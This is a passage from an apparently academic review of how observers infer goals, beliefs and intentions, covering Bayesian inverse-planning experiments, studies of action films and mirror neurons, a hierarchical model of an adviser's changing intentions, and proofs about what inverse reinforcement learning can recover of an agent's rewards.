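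There is also no hidden fact about the dot that would settle which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues made each path by first choosing the dot's goal and then choosing whether it went around the wall or through the gap. A dot that went around the wall and then turned towards B had therefore been heading for B all along, by an inefficient route. Participants first favoured A and then switched to B. The best model did the same, explaining the dot's turn as a change of goal.

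The model therefore describes the participants' judgments well, but the high correlation is not evidence that the model or the participants inferred the agent's goal correctly. Researchers can check this only with an agent whose goal they know independently, as in the tests against known causes in a later section. The same limit applies to the other correlations with human ratings in this section.

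### Subgoals, and how to avoid inventing them

In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien take four example paths to a visible goal. After each path, they rated which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. One route was direct and the other passed through a possible subgoal. The eight conditions varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was near the final goal or far from it.

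Participants predicted the indirect route when the alien's earlier paths had made detours that no wall explained. They grew more confident as more paths from different starting points passed through the same square. Longer detours were stronger evidence of a subgoal. Participants did not infer a subgoal when the alien had detoured only to get around a wall.

The subgoal model's predictions closely matched these judgements. The single-goal model always predicts the direct route, which explains its correlation of about zero. The changing-goal model treats each past detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes rather than the alien's return to the same square.

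However, allowing subgoals risks overfitting. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough list of subgoals can fit any path. If a man's walk home varies a little from day to day, we could invent a separate errand to explain every bend. They answer that Bayesian inference weighs the better fit of a complex goal against its lower prior probability.

Here is an illustration with partly invented numbers. The grid in this experiment had 136 squares. Suppose the prior probability of a subgoal is 0.6, spread evenly over the squares, which leaves 0.4 for having no subgoal. Each square then has a prior of about 0.0044, so "no subgoal" starts about 91 times as probable as "a subgoal at this square". Suppose also that a detour through the square is 20 times as likely if the square is a subgoal as it is if there is no subgoal. After one such detour, the odds are still 4.5 to 1 against the subgoal.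 After two they are 4.4 to 1 in favour, and after three they are 88 to 1 in favour.

A second subgoal, with its prior probability also spread over 136 squares, would be worth adding only if it made the paths at least 136 times as likely. The experiment did not test this, because the subgoal model allowed at most one subgoal. The penalty also depends on the prior, so a modeller who strongly expected errands at certain shops would need much less evidence to infer them.

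A different model best predicted participants' judgements in the third experiment, and Baker and colleagues suggest that participants had inferred what kind of goals the agents had, as in the two-level hierarchy mentioned earlier. To check this, they calculated how probable all the stimuli in each experiment were under each model. In every experiment, the model under which the stimuli were most probable also best predicted the judgements. In the first, the stimuli were about 16,000 times as probable under the changing-goal model as under the subgoal model. The match is suggestive, but it covers only three experiments, and the calculation does not show that participants changed their assumptions as they saw more evidence.

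Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, allowed more than one subgoal. Their 29 participants watched a warehouse worker deliver items. Each job had one or more lists of one to three items, and the worker followed one list on each trip. The worker could also pick up extra items when this added no steps, so collecting an item did not prove it was on the list. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight trips and had to work out how many lists there were and what was on them.

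The model allows any number of lists but strongly favours reusing one. If seven trips have all followed the same list, the prior probability that the eighth does too is 7/7.015, and the prior probability that it follows a new list is 0.015/7.015. The two explanations therefore become equally probable only when the eighth trip is about 470 times as likely under the new list as under the old one.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers. The correlation was only 0.644 for a version that analysed each trip separately, and 0.495 for a rule that put every collected item on the list. In one job, the worker went out of the way for item 5 on every trip, and the participants inferred a list containing only that item. In another, the worker never left a shortest route, yet the participants and the model both inferred that one list contained item 1 and another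 contained item 3. With no detours as evidence, this inference depended on whether the worker would have passed those items so often by coincidence.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied an agent who, unlike the one in the mazes, could not see everything. A student leaves his office to buy lunch. The campus has two parking spots and three food trucks that might use them, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. He can see the Korean truck nearby, but a building blocks his view of the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

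The participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. A model that allows only visible objects as goals could not explain this inference.

The 2017 model describes the student with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state and assigns probabilities to the rest. For a single action, the calculation is

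P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The student starts with beliefs and desires, sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and then chooses where to walk. The observer works backwards from the student's path to infer his beliefs and desires, considering every combination on a grid of possible values.

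Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios. They rated how much the student liked each truck, and what he had believed about the hidden spot before he set off. The table compares the full model with two models that each lack one part of it, and with a rule based on motion cues.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
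| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The results for beliefs are weaker. The motion cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. This somewhat overstates how well the cues did, because Baker and colleagues fitted ten separate weights to the ratings, and the resulting predictions mostly fell into two clusters. Still, the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer the full model. The reason to prefer it is that a single model predicts both kinds of rating.

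The desire ratings differed mainly between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning, so they also test fewer distinctions than there are scenarios. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The partial correlation for belief ratings was 0.28, so the model captured some of the effect of small changes in layout on those ratings.

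Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had reported similar correlations for the same design, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. They explain the difference by suggesting that actions often point directly to what someone wants. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her movement shows that she wants it, but not what she believes is in it.

Different combinations of belief and desire can also explain the same action. If we ignore the walk back, a student who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of finding a truck worth 100 units more to him has as much reason to look as one who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of finding a truck worth 20 units more. In the experiment, the student's next move sometimes helps distinguish these explanations, since turning back on seeing the Lebanese truck rules out a strong desire for Lebanese food. When it doesn't help, the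 model relies on its roughly uniform prior.

The 2017 analysis omits five of the 78 scenarios in the original design. In these five, no combination of beliefs and desires would make the student's route rational, and they produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 paper. The high correlations therefore describe how people interpret agents who behave sensibly, and the model isn't built to explain how people interpret senseless behaviour.

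In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues reversed the task. They told 176 people that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and asked them where the carts were. Carts A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the agent looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and then returns to eat at the north one. He would have stayed in the north if he had seen A open there, and he would not have settled for C without checking the east spot. So B is in the north, A is in the west but closed, and C is in the east. Most participants reached this answer.

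Over 19 scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a model based on motion cues. This supports the full model more strongly than the belief ratings do, because the cue-based model did much worse even with 48 fitted weights.

The 2017 paper also raises the possibility that people expect others to be rational when they are not. People may really move efficiently through space towards food, but with more complicated choices, a model could predict an observer's judgements perfectly because it is built on the same mistaken assumption of rationality.

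### When there are many possible plans

Inverse planning assumes that the observer compares what the agent did with everything it could have done. This comparison is manageable when the environment has one wall with one gap. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018), an agent collects coloured parts to build a product. The grid contains several copies of the parts, so many different routes can lead to each product. In nine tasks, forty-seven people in Japan saw part of a route and rated four possible products.

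Full inverse planning lowers the probability that an agent is making a given product if the agent has passed up a shorter way of making it, but people may not notice the shorter way. Nakahashi and Yamada therefore proposed a model that favours predictable plans, meaning those with little left to do after the steps so far. Their equations replace the probability of the actions given a plan with the probability of the plan given the actions. They intend this to describe an observer who considers only the plans that come easily to mind. It would be an odd description of an agent, because it makes the plan depend on the actions.

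The correlation with the ratings was 0.916 for the new model and 0.765 for full inverse planning. The full model also tended to do worse when the agent had more parts left to collect, and so more possible plans. Nakahashi and Yamada chose tasks on which the two models would disagree, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary cases. The full model fitted some participants better, which an average over participants would hide. In the 2009 mazes, people did take account of the gap that the dot had ignored. Perhaps people reason about unused alternatives when one or two are in plain view, but not when there are dozens.

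The effort a plan takes can also depend on the agent's body and on physics. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, asked 60 people to judge the goals and actions of someone rearranging blocks. Pulling out one block may let the blocks above it drop into place, which saves moving them by hand. A model that simulated gravity matched people's judgements better than the same model without it, and better than simple geometric rules or ChatGPT 5.0. The model measures effort by the energy of the movements, but it still did better than the alternatives when Shah and colleagues used the length of the plan instead. The results therefore give stronger support to the idea that people take physics into account than to any exact measure of effort.

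Nearly all of these studies collect ratings, but *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do with their inferences. In its game, a player searching for treasure could either move or watch another character who might know the way on each turn. The best model inferred that character's goal and beliefs, and weighed the value of watching against the turns it used up. In four experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and how long people watched was between 0.90 and 0.95. A version that made the same inferences but ignored the turns used up watched for too long.

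### Relationships as part of the environment

Alice and Bob buy a burrito and take bites from it in turn. They may be a couple, they may be very hungry, or there may be no knife. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat the relationship as part of the environment, like a wall that makes some actions more costly. The value of an action is

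value = reward − physical effort − discomfort

The reward rises with the pair's desire for the food. The discomfort rises with how much the action exposes them to each other, for instance through saliva, and is lower the more intimate their relationship is.

An example with invented numbers shows how the explanations compete. Suppose the burrito is worth 3 units, and the discomfort of biting it in turn reduces that value by 0.4 for a couple and 3.6 for two colleagues. They could instead fetch a knife to cut it, or walk away for a value of 0. If the effort of fetching a nearby knife reduces the value by 0.5, softmax choice with β = 1 gives a 51 per cent chance that a couple would share bites and a 4 per cent chance that colleagues would. With even prior odds, seeing the pair share bites makes it 93 per cent likely that they are a couple. If the knife is far enough away that the reduction is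 3, the two chances become 87 and 22 per cent, and the posterior probability that they are a couple falls to 80 per cent, because the difficulty of getting the knife partly explains why they shared bites.

People's judgements followed the same pattern in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in total. Participants read short stories about two people and rated the pair's desire, relationship or physical situation before and after learning what the pair did. They took sharing bites as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair badly wanted the food or when a knife was hard to get. When they knew the relationship was formal, they took sharing bites as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food.

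A model without the discomfort term could not reproduce the effects of the relationship. A model with only that term could treat sharing bites as evidence of intimacy, but could not account for hunger or a distant knife. The full model also worked for other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret. With the weights for reward, effort and discomfort taken from the food stories alone, its predictions correlated with judgements about the other stories at 0.977.

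The main correlations were about 0.99, but they are not directly comparable with the 0.78 for beliefs about food trucks, because Chen and colleagues averaged the judgements in each condition over 16 stories. This removes much of the variation that a model might fail to predict. In the food-truck study, averaging within the seven types of scenario raised the correlation for beliefs from 0.78 to 0.91. After examining the model's errors, Chen and colleagues also added a rule, which they had not preregistered, that gives more weight to certain unchosen actions when the observed one is surprising.

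A language model, Llama 3.3, suggested what else the pair could have done and scored each option for effort and exposure. This let the researchers use everyday stories instead of grids, but it means that the predictions depend on the language model's estimates of what is normal. To fit the model, Chen and colleagues also had to assume a value for the pair's β (they used 1), because choices alone cannot separate β from the overall scale of rewards and costs, as explained earlier.

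All the participants lived in the United States, and the stories described American settings. The same meal would be much weaker evidence of a close relationship in a place where new acquaintances routinely eat from one dish.

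## Movement and brain studies of intentions at different levels

In the maze studies, participants watched an agent cross a whole scene. Other experiments show people a film of a hand, stop it before the movement is complete, and ask what the hand was about to do. Experimenters can independently vary how much of the movement people see and what they expect, and measure how much each contributes to the answer.

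In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) distinguish several kinds of intention that people might infer from such a film. A basic intention has a simple motor goal, such as lifting a block. A superordinate intention is the wider purpose of a series of acts, such as building a particular shape. Either kind is also a social intention if it concerns another person, such as a partner the actor might cooperate with. These are all goals in the sense used earlier, since none of the tasks tests whether the actor would stick to them.

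Lifting a block and turning it require different movements, so the movement usually identifies a basic intention. It identifies the wider purpose less reliably, since one act can serve several purposes, as with the friend pouring water.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take a cup by the handle 60 per cent of the time when they are about to drink and 40 per cent of the time when they are clearing the table. An observer with even prior odds who clearly sees the hand go for the handle can favour drinking by only 1.5 to 1. If the observer sees a film of the reach so short that the odds of a handle grasp are only 9 to 1, the odds of drinking fall to about 1.4 to 1, because the grasp is now uncertain too. This calculation assumes that the purpose affects only the choice of grasp. People who are about to drink might also move their fingers a little differently on the way to the handle,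 and the film would then tell the observer more about the purpose.

### Films of hands, cut short

Chambon and colleagues ran four experiments, each with 30 new participants. In the first, a hand lifted, turned or moved a block. In the second, three such acts in a row built one of three shapes. Different sequences could produce the same shape, and each act was equally common at every step, so participants could not learn to expect a shape by expecting one act.

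The other two experiments showed a game between two players. In the third, a player cooperated by moving an object to the centre and defected by rotating it in place. In the fourth, the players lined up objects by colour or orientation, and either could be cooperative, depending on the arrangement so far.

In the first session of each experiment, every intention was equally likely. In the second session, the experimenters made one more common. In the first experiment, the more common intention occurred 55 per cent of the time and the other two 22 per cent each. In the games, the second player usually answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a strategy known as tit for tat.

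Participants learned these frequencies from films that ran for 1,880 milliseconds after the movement began, long enough for them to answer correctly about 98 per cent of the time. The test films stopped after 1,480, 1,560 or 1,640 milliseconds. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test films in the second session, first for the likely intention and then for the unlikely ones.

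| Type of intention | 1,480 ms | 1,560 ms | 1,640 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, non-social | 57.2 / 38.3 | 69.4 / 62.2 | 95.5 / 91.3 |
| Superordinate, non-social | 65.0 / 40.8 | 77.5 / 61.6 | 98.7 / 93.3 |
| Basic, social | 64.9 / 41.6 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 95.5 / 86.6 |
| Superordinate, social | 64.1 / 36.1 | 76.1 / 56.3 | 97.2 / 80.2 |

Expectations influenced people's judgments most when the films showed little of the movement. For basic non-social intentions, the difference between likely and unlikely intentions was statistically reliable only in the shortest films. For superordinate non-social intentions, it was reliable at the two shorter lengths, and for social intentions, it was reliable at all three. Chambon and colleagues conclude that people rely more on prior knowledge as intentions become more abstract.

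The conclusion is better supported for superordinate intentions than for social ones. Participants already recognised tit-for-tat moves somewhat more easily in the first session, before the experimenters had made them common. Averaged over the three lengths, the gap in the second session was 17.7 percentage points in the social experiments and 12.6 in the non-social ones. Subtracting the gap from the first session reduces these to 12.9 and 12.2. Most of the extra reliance on expectations in the games therefore came from a preference that people already had before the experiment, though that preference may well be a prior too. After the same subtraction, superordinate and basic intentions still differ clearly, at 15.3 points against 9.8.

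The social tasks also offered two possible answers and the non-social tasks three. In the shortest films of the first session, people scored about 49 per cent in both social experiments, no better than guessing. They scored 43 and 49 per cent in the non-social ones, where guessing would give 33. So although the scores were similar, people had learned less from the movement in the social tasks, and someone who learns nothing from it can rely only on expectations.

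In all four experiments, participants named the last act, such as "turn", and never the shape or the strategy. The results show how expecting a purpose affects how people recognize a movement, which is slightly different from how they infer the purpose. The results also agree with Bayes' rule only qualitatively. Chambon and colleagues compared accuracy and speed between conditions but did not fit a Bayesian model, so we can't tell whether participants weighted the prior and the movement correctly.

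### Whether a grasp reveals what it is for

A grasp might differ slightly depending on its purpose without anyone noticing. Researchers can test whether the difference exists by measuring the hand's position and speed and seeing how well a computer program sorts the grasps by purpose. To test whether people use the difference, researchers must show them the same grasps, with every purpose equally likely and no surroundings that hint at the purpose.

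Suppose people about to pour from a bottle grip it near the neck 70 per cent of the time, and people about to move it do so 30 per cent of the time. A program that measured the height of the grip would identify the intention correctly 70 per cent of the time. An observer who watched only the speed of the wrist, which is the same in both cases, would be right half the time. Telling that observer to watch the grip instead could raise their accuracy to 70 per cent without any change in the movement.

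The first sessions of the 2011 experiments come close to the test with human observers. When people had no reason to favour lifting, turning or moving, they were right 43 per cent of the time after 1,480 milliseconds and 94 per cent after 1,640. People evidently use information in the movement to identify the motor goal, and much of that information appears within those 160 milliseconds.

The guessing in the social experiments is harder to interpret. The shortest films may have contained no useful information, or they may have contained some that people missed. Chambon and colleagues thought people might move differently when they cooperate than when they defect, so they kept cooperation and defection equally common to prevent any such difference from favouring the likely strategy.

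None of this establishes that a grasp reveals a wider purpose. Bach, Nicholson and Hudson (2014), in *The affordance-matching hypothesis*, point out that people use virtually the same movement to insert a bank card into a cash machine and a ticket into a ticket machine. Observers can tell these actions apart by the objects, because they know what each object is for and how to handle it. Sometimes the movement does help. Someone can use a fork to spear a carrot or mash it, and the way they hold the fork may be enough to show which they will do. How informative a movement is depends on which purposes the observer is choosing between.

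Information about a person's intention can seem to come from the hand's movement when it actually comes from the object. Bach and colleagues describe an experiment in which children looked ahead to a person's mouth when the person grasped a cup, and towards the ear when the person grasped a telephone. The children were anticipating the purpose, but they could have done so from knowing what cups and telephones are for, whether or not the fingers moved differently.

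### The mirror-neuron dispute

In the early 1990s, researchers recording from the brains of macaque monkeys found cells that fire both when the monkey performs an act, such as grasping, and when it sees someone else perform it. They called these mirror neurons. According to the direct-matching hypothesis, an observer understands an act by activating the motor pattern that would produce it. This could explain how someone recognises a grasp, but it does not by itself explain how they infer the reason for it.

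Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, argued that mirror areas also register the reason for an action. They scanned 23 people watching three kinds of film. One showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. Another showed a table with no hand, either set for tea or left uncleared afterwards. The third showed the hand grasping the cup at one of these tables, which suggested that the person meant to drink or to clear up.

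Part of the right inferior frontal cortex, in a region associated with mirror neurons, responded most to the third kind. It also responded more strongly to the grasp at the laid table than to the grasp at the used one, but its responses to the two tables without a hand did not reliably differ. The response was the same whether the experimenters had asked people to work out the intention or just to watch. Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that some cells in this area code the "why" of an action.

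The films showed the same two grips equally often at both tables, so viewers could tell whether the person was about to drink only from the tea things, not from the grip. The study is therefore evidence that this area responds to a combination of act and setting, but not that it extracts the purpose from the movement.

The difference might also reflect something other than intention, such as how appealing the act is. Recordings from monkeys give some reason to suspect this. Kilner and Lemon's (2013) review, *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, reports that 40 of 87 mirror neurons in one study fired more when the experimenter grasped an object associated with a reward, and 11 fired more when there was no reward. In experiments on another brain area, 53 per cent of mirror neurons fired more when the experimenter grasped something to eat it, and 17 per cent when the experimenter grasped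 it to put it in a container. The value of food to a monkey could account for part of the second result, even though the neurons seem to code the purpose of the grasp.

Kilner and Lemon left imaging studies out of their review because scanners cannot yet detect mirror neurons unambiguously. A scan averages over many cells, and most human studies, including the teacup study, have people watch actions without performing any. The overlap with the areas where mirror neurons were found in monkeys is only suggestive.

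*The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) raised a more basic objection. Dr Jekyll takes up a scalpel to cure a patient, and Mr Hyde makes exactly the same movement to cause pain. An observer who copies the movement internally cannot tell from the copy which intention caused it.

In a later paper, *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, Jacob (2008) reverses the usual order. On this account, the observer first represents the intention by some other means, and the mirror neurons then compute which motor command would carry it out. This would explain the teacup result at least as well as Iacoboni and colleagues' account does. The observer would infer from the laid table that the actor intends to drink, and the motor areas would then prepare for what a drinker would do next.

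The predictive-coding account, which James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed in 2007, avoids the objection in a different way. It starts from the hierarchy of expectations already described, from the intention down to the movement. Press and colleagues, who include Kilner, explain that the observer compares the predicted movement with what the hand does and sends any mismatch, the prediction error, back up the hierarchy to revise the guess about the grasp and perhaps the purpose. This repeats until the errors at all levels are as small as possible, which should leave the most probable explanation.

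Predictive coding thus uses context to choose between intentions that the movement alone cannot distinguish. In the case of Jekyll and Hyde, both intentions predict the same movement, so they produce the same error. If Dr Watson has learned that 999 of every 1,000 people who pick up a scalpel in an operating theatre mean to cure someone, he is 99.9 per cent confident of that intention before he sees the grasp, and seeing it doesn't change his confidence. He would be just as confident that Mr Hyde meant to cure someone if Hyde picked up a scalpel in the same theatre.

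Moving the scene to a cellar would change Watson's mind only because he already associates cellars and scalpels with harm. If he has never conceived of anyone wanting what Hyde wants, that intention has a prior of zero, and no setting will raise it. The reply explains how an observer can reach a definite answer about an ambiguous movement, but the observer's confidence comes from the prior.

The two later accounts still differ on whether the motor system helps infer the intention or only predicts what follows from it. Some findings fit both accounts. In one experiment that Kilner and Lemon review, 19 of 37 mirror neurons fired even when a screen hid the end of the grasp. Those neurons must have been responding to an expectation, which could have come from the motor system or from elsewhere.

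Hilt, Gueugneau and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*, tested prediction against direct matching by vibrating people's hamstrings, which creates an illusion of leg movement. The vibration made people about 8 per cent faster when they imagined walking nine metres forwards, and about 8 per cent slower when they imagined walking backwards. Another nine people watched only the first three metres of someone's walk and judged when the walker would arrive. Vibration shifted these judgements the opposite way. This is consistent with observers comparing the walker with their own prediction, because if the prediction runs too fast, the walker seems slow. The experiment supports prediction over matching, but observers judged only when the walker would arrive, not why the walker was going there.

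A more direct test would be to alter the motor system and see whether people then misjudge intentions. Experimenters have already altered it by training people to lift a foot whenever they saw a hand lift, and a hand whenever they saw a foot lift. Afterwards, areas that normally respond more to the sight of hands responded more to the sight of feet. Some critics took this as evidence against these areas having a role in understanding, because the participants presumably did not start mistaking hands for feet. Press and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether the training affected understanding. However, Bach and colleagues found little evidence in 2014 that damage to motor areas, or magnetic stimulation of them, stops people from understanding actions.

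### What brain activity adds

In *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2017) studied how the brain weighs prior expectations against evidence. They scanned 18 people on successive days with shortened films like those in the 2011 study. One experiment compared basic with superordinate intentions, and the other non-social with social ones. This time, the likely intention occurred about two thirds of the time. Participants again relied more on prior expectations when the film was short, and more for superordinate and social intentions.

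Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, followed the same pattern in all four conditions. It rose with the strength of the expectation, and rose more steeply when there was less to see. People whose answers showed this pattern more strongly also tended to show it more strongly in their brain activity, though 18 people are too few to tell how strong the relation is.

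For superordinate and social intentions, activity in this prefrontal area was also more closely correlated with activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is often active when people think about other minds. Correlation doesn't show which area influences the other, so Chambon and colleagues compared eight models of how the areas might influence one another. In the best model of each experiment, the type of intention changed the prefrontal area's influence on the temporo-parietal junction, but not the junction's influence on the prefrontal area. The probability that this model was the most common of the eight was 75 per cent in the first experiment and 71 per cent in the second, which is moderate support, and only relative to the other seven models. Chambon and colleagues also suggest that the prefrontal area damps down incoming visual evidence,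 but they describe this as speculation.

Scans of this kind can provide information that observers' answers don't. Two observers might give the same answer, one because of a strong expectation and the other because of a clear view, and a measure of how much each factor contributed could help tell them apart. A scan might also pick up a response to a detail of the movement that the observer never uses.

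A scan of the observer's brain cannot confirm that the observer is right. The brain gets information about the actor's intention only through what the observer sees, hears and already believes. If Jekyll and Hyde make the same movement in the same room, and Watson believes the same things on both occasions, no one could use a scan of Watson's brain to tell which man he was watching. In the 2011 and 2017 experiments, the experimenters could count an answer as correct because they knew which act the film showed, but the person in the film may have intended only to follow their instructions.

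### An adviser whose intentions change

In all these films the intention stays the same until the end. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) studied how people track an intention that may change. Sixteen pairs of men played a game in which one, the player, predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave one colour a 55 to 75 per cent chance. The other, the adviser, had information that was right 80 per cent of the time and held up a card to recommend a colour.

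The player earned a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points and 20 for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and 10 if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead once the player reached 35, and to help again if the player got past 50 anyway. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and might change his mind, but did not know what those incentives were.

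One wrong tip proves little, because even an honest adviser is wrong a fifth of the time. Suppose the player starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the adviser is honest, and that a dishonest adviser always recommends the opposite of what his information suggests. A wrong tip is then four times as likely from a dishonest adviser. One wrong tip cuts the odds to 9 to 4, and a second cuts them to 9 to 16. If the adviser might have switched sides, the player should give less weight to his earlier good behaviour.

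The model has three levels. The lowest is whether the present tip is accurate, the next is the adviser's current tendency to give accurate tips, and the highest is how quickly that tendency is changing, which Diaconescu and colleagues call its volatility. After each outcome, the model revises its estimates in proportion to the prediction error. Less certain estimates are revised more, so a player who thinks the adviser's tendency is changing quickly learns faster.

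For example, suppose a player expects accurate advice with probability 0.9 and then gets a wrong tip. If he thinks the adviser's intention is steady, he might move his estimate 5 per cent of the way towards zero, to 0.855. If he suspects the intention has changed, he might move it halfway, to 0.45. The simpler Rescorla-Wagner learning rule always moves the estimate by the same fraction.

Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models of the players' choices. The best model had all three levels, combined the advice with the pie chart, and made choices less predictable when the adviser seemed volatile. The probability that it described more players than any other model was above 99 per cent. On average, the players gave the advice a weight of 0.39 and the chart 0.61, although the adviser knew more. The model's estimates also agreed with the players' ratings of the adviser as helpful, uninformative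 or misleading, but the simpler learning rule's estimates did not.

The advisers could say afterwards what they had been trying to do, which is unusual in this kind of research. Four had meant to help throughout, and 85 per cent of their tips were right. Three had set out to confuse the player from the start; 56 per cent of their tips were right, and only they earned the larger bonus. The other nine had changed strategy as the incentives changed. (The paper's discussion counts nine advisers with a fixed strategy, which conflicts with its results.) Players paired with consistently helpful advisers gave the advice more weight and treated the adviser as more stable.

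A control task tested how far these results concern intentions. The adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from decks whose cards were right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, so he could not intend to help or mislead. Players predicted correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in the original task, and gave the advice less weight. Three-level models still explained their choices better than simpler models did. Only the link between volatility and unpredictable choices was no longer clear.

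People seem to learn in much the same way from any source whose reliability changes, whether or not it has a mind. The model's "intention" is a tendency to be accurate, and the model does not represent the adviser's bonus or why he would want the player to stop at 50 points. A player using it could notice that the advice had turned bad, but would have to notice each new change as it happened, whereas someone who had guessed the incentives could predict the next one.

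Even the adviser's tendency is hard to infer from a few tips. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, a follow-up using a version of the same game, distinguishes changes in the adviser's strategy from noise within one strategy, such as being honest 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. Either can produce a short run of wrong tips. The player should drop his old opinion of the adviser if the strategy has changed, but mostly keep it if the run was due to chance.

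## Proofs about what a rational agent's behaviour reveals of its aims

A player who has heard only a few tips may misjudge an adviser for lack of data. But even an observer who watched an agent in one environment forever, and so learned its policy exactly, could not work out its reward function. This would be true even if she also knew the planner, and that the agent's beliefs about its environment were correct. There are proofs of how much about the reward function would remain unknown.

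Economists study this problem as dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. The agent's policy is enough to predict its behaviour in the same environment, but the reward matters when the environment changes. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it, so past purchases alone are little help in predicting what Danes would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated the preferences behind those purchases and used them to make the prediction.

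### Counting the unknowns

In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions in each, a policy has 20 free numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one, which leaves two free. The reward function has 30, one for each action in each state. The agent's beliefs about where each action leads have 270, because each of the 30 pairs of state and action needs ten probabilities, of which nine are free. The discount factor, γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, adds one more. Someone who knows only the policy therefore has 20 numbers from which to infer 301 unknown ones.

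Researchers usually shrink the problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct and fixing γ in advance. This still leaves 30 unknown rewards and 20 known numbers, a shortfall of 10, which is also the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the observer in this setting always lacks exactly one number per state.

### Choices reveal only differences in value

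The reason lies in the softmax rule. If Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, including everything the agent expects afterwards, then for any two actions

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β × [Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]

An agent that goes left 73 per cent of the time and right 27 per cent goes left about 2.7 times as often as right. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so β times the difference in value between the two actions is also about 1. Adding 50 to the value of both actions would not change how often the observer sees the agent choose each one.

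The formula depends on β and the difference in value only through their product, so we cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards by observing choices, as noted earlier. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting β to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

The agent's inconsistency helps the observer. If the agent always went left, she would learn at most that left is better, not by how much. She could not even rule out that the agent is indifferent and happens to go left, because every action is optimal for an indifferent agent. An indifferent softmax agent would go left only half the time.

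An observer can't tell from the choices why they vary, either. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the action it likes best at that moment, but its preferences fluctuate unseen by the observer. In the machine-learning model, the agent's preferences are steady and it gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable units and the same rewards, both models give every sequence of states and actions the same probability. For example, a man who buys rye bread on 73 per cent of his visits to the bakery may have a changeable appetite or a taste for variety, and both explanations fit his purchases equally well.

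### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

The missing number per state allows a whole family of different rewards to produce one policy. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action might lead to. Researchers call this reward shaping. It works like a deposit. On entering a state the agent receives an amount, and on leaving it pays the same amount back, once we allow for discounting. Over the whole future everything cancels except −h(s) for the state the agent is in now, so every action available there loses the same amount:

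Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the policy.

The converse also holds. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, for the economists' model, that two reward functions which produce the same policy can differ only by shaping. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the machine-learning model. An observer who knows the policy can pick any value v for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both:

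r(s,a) = (1/β) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

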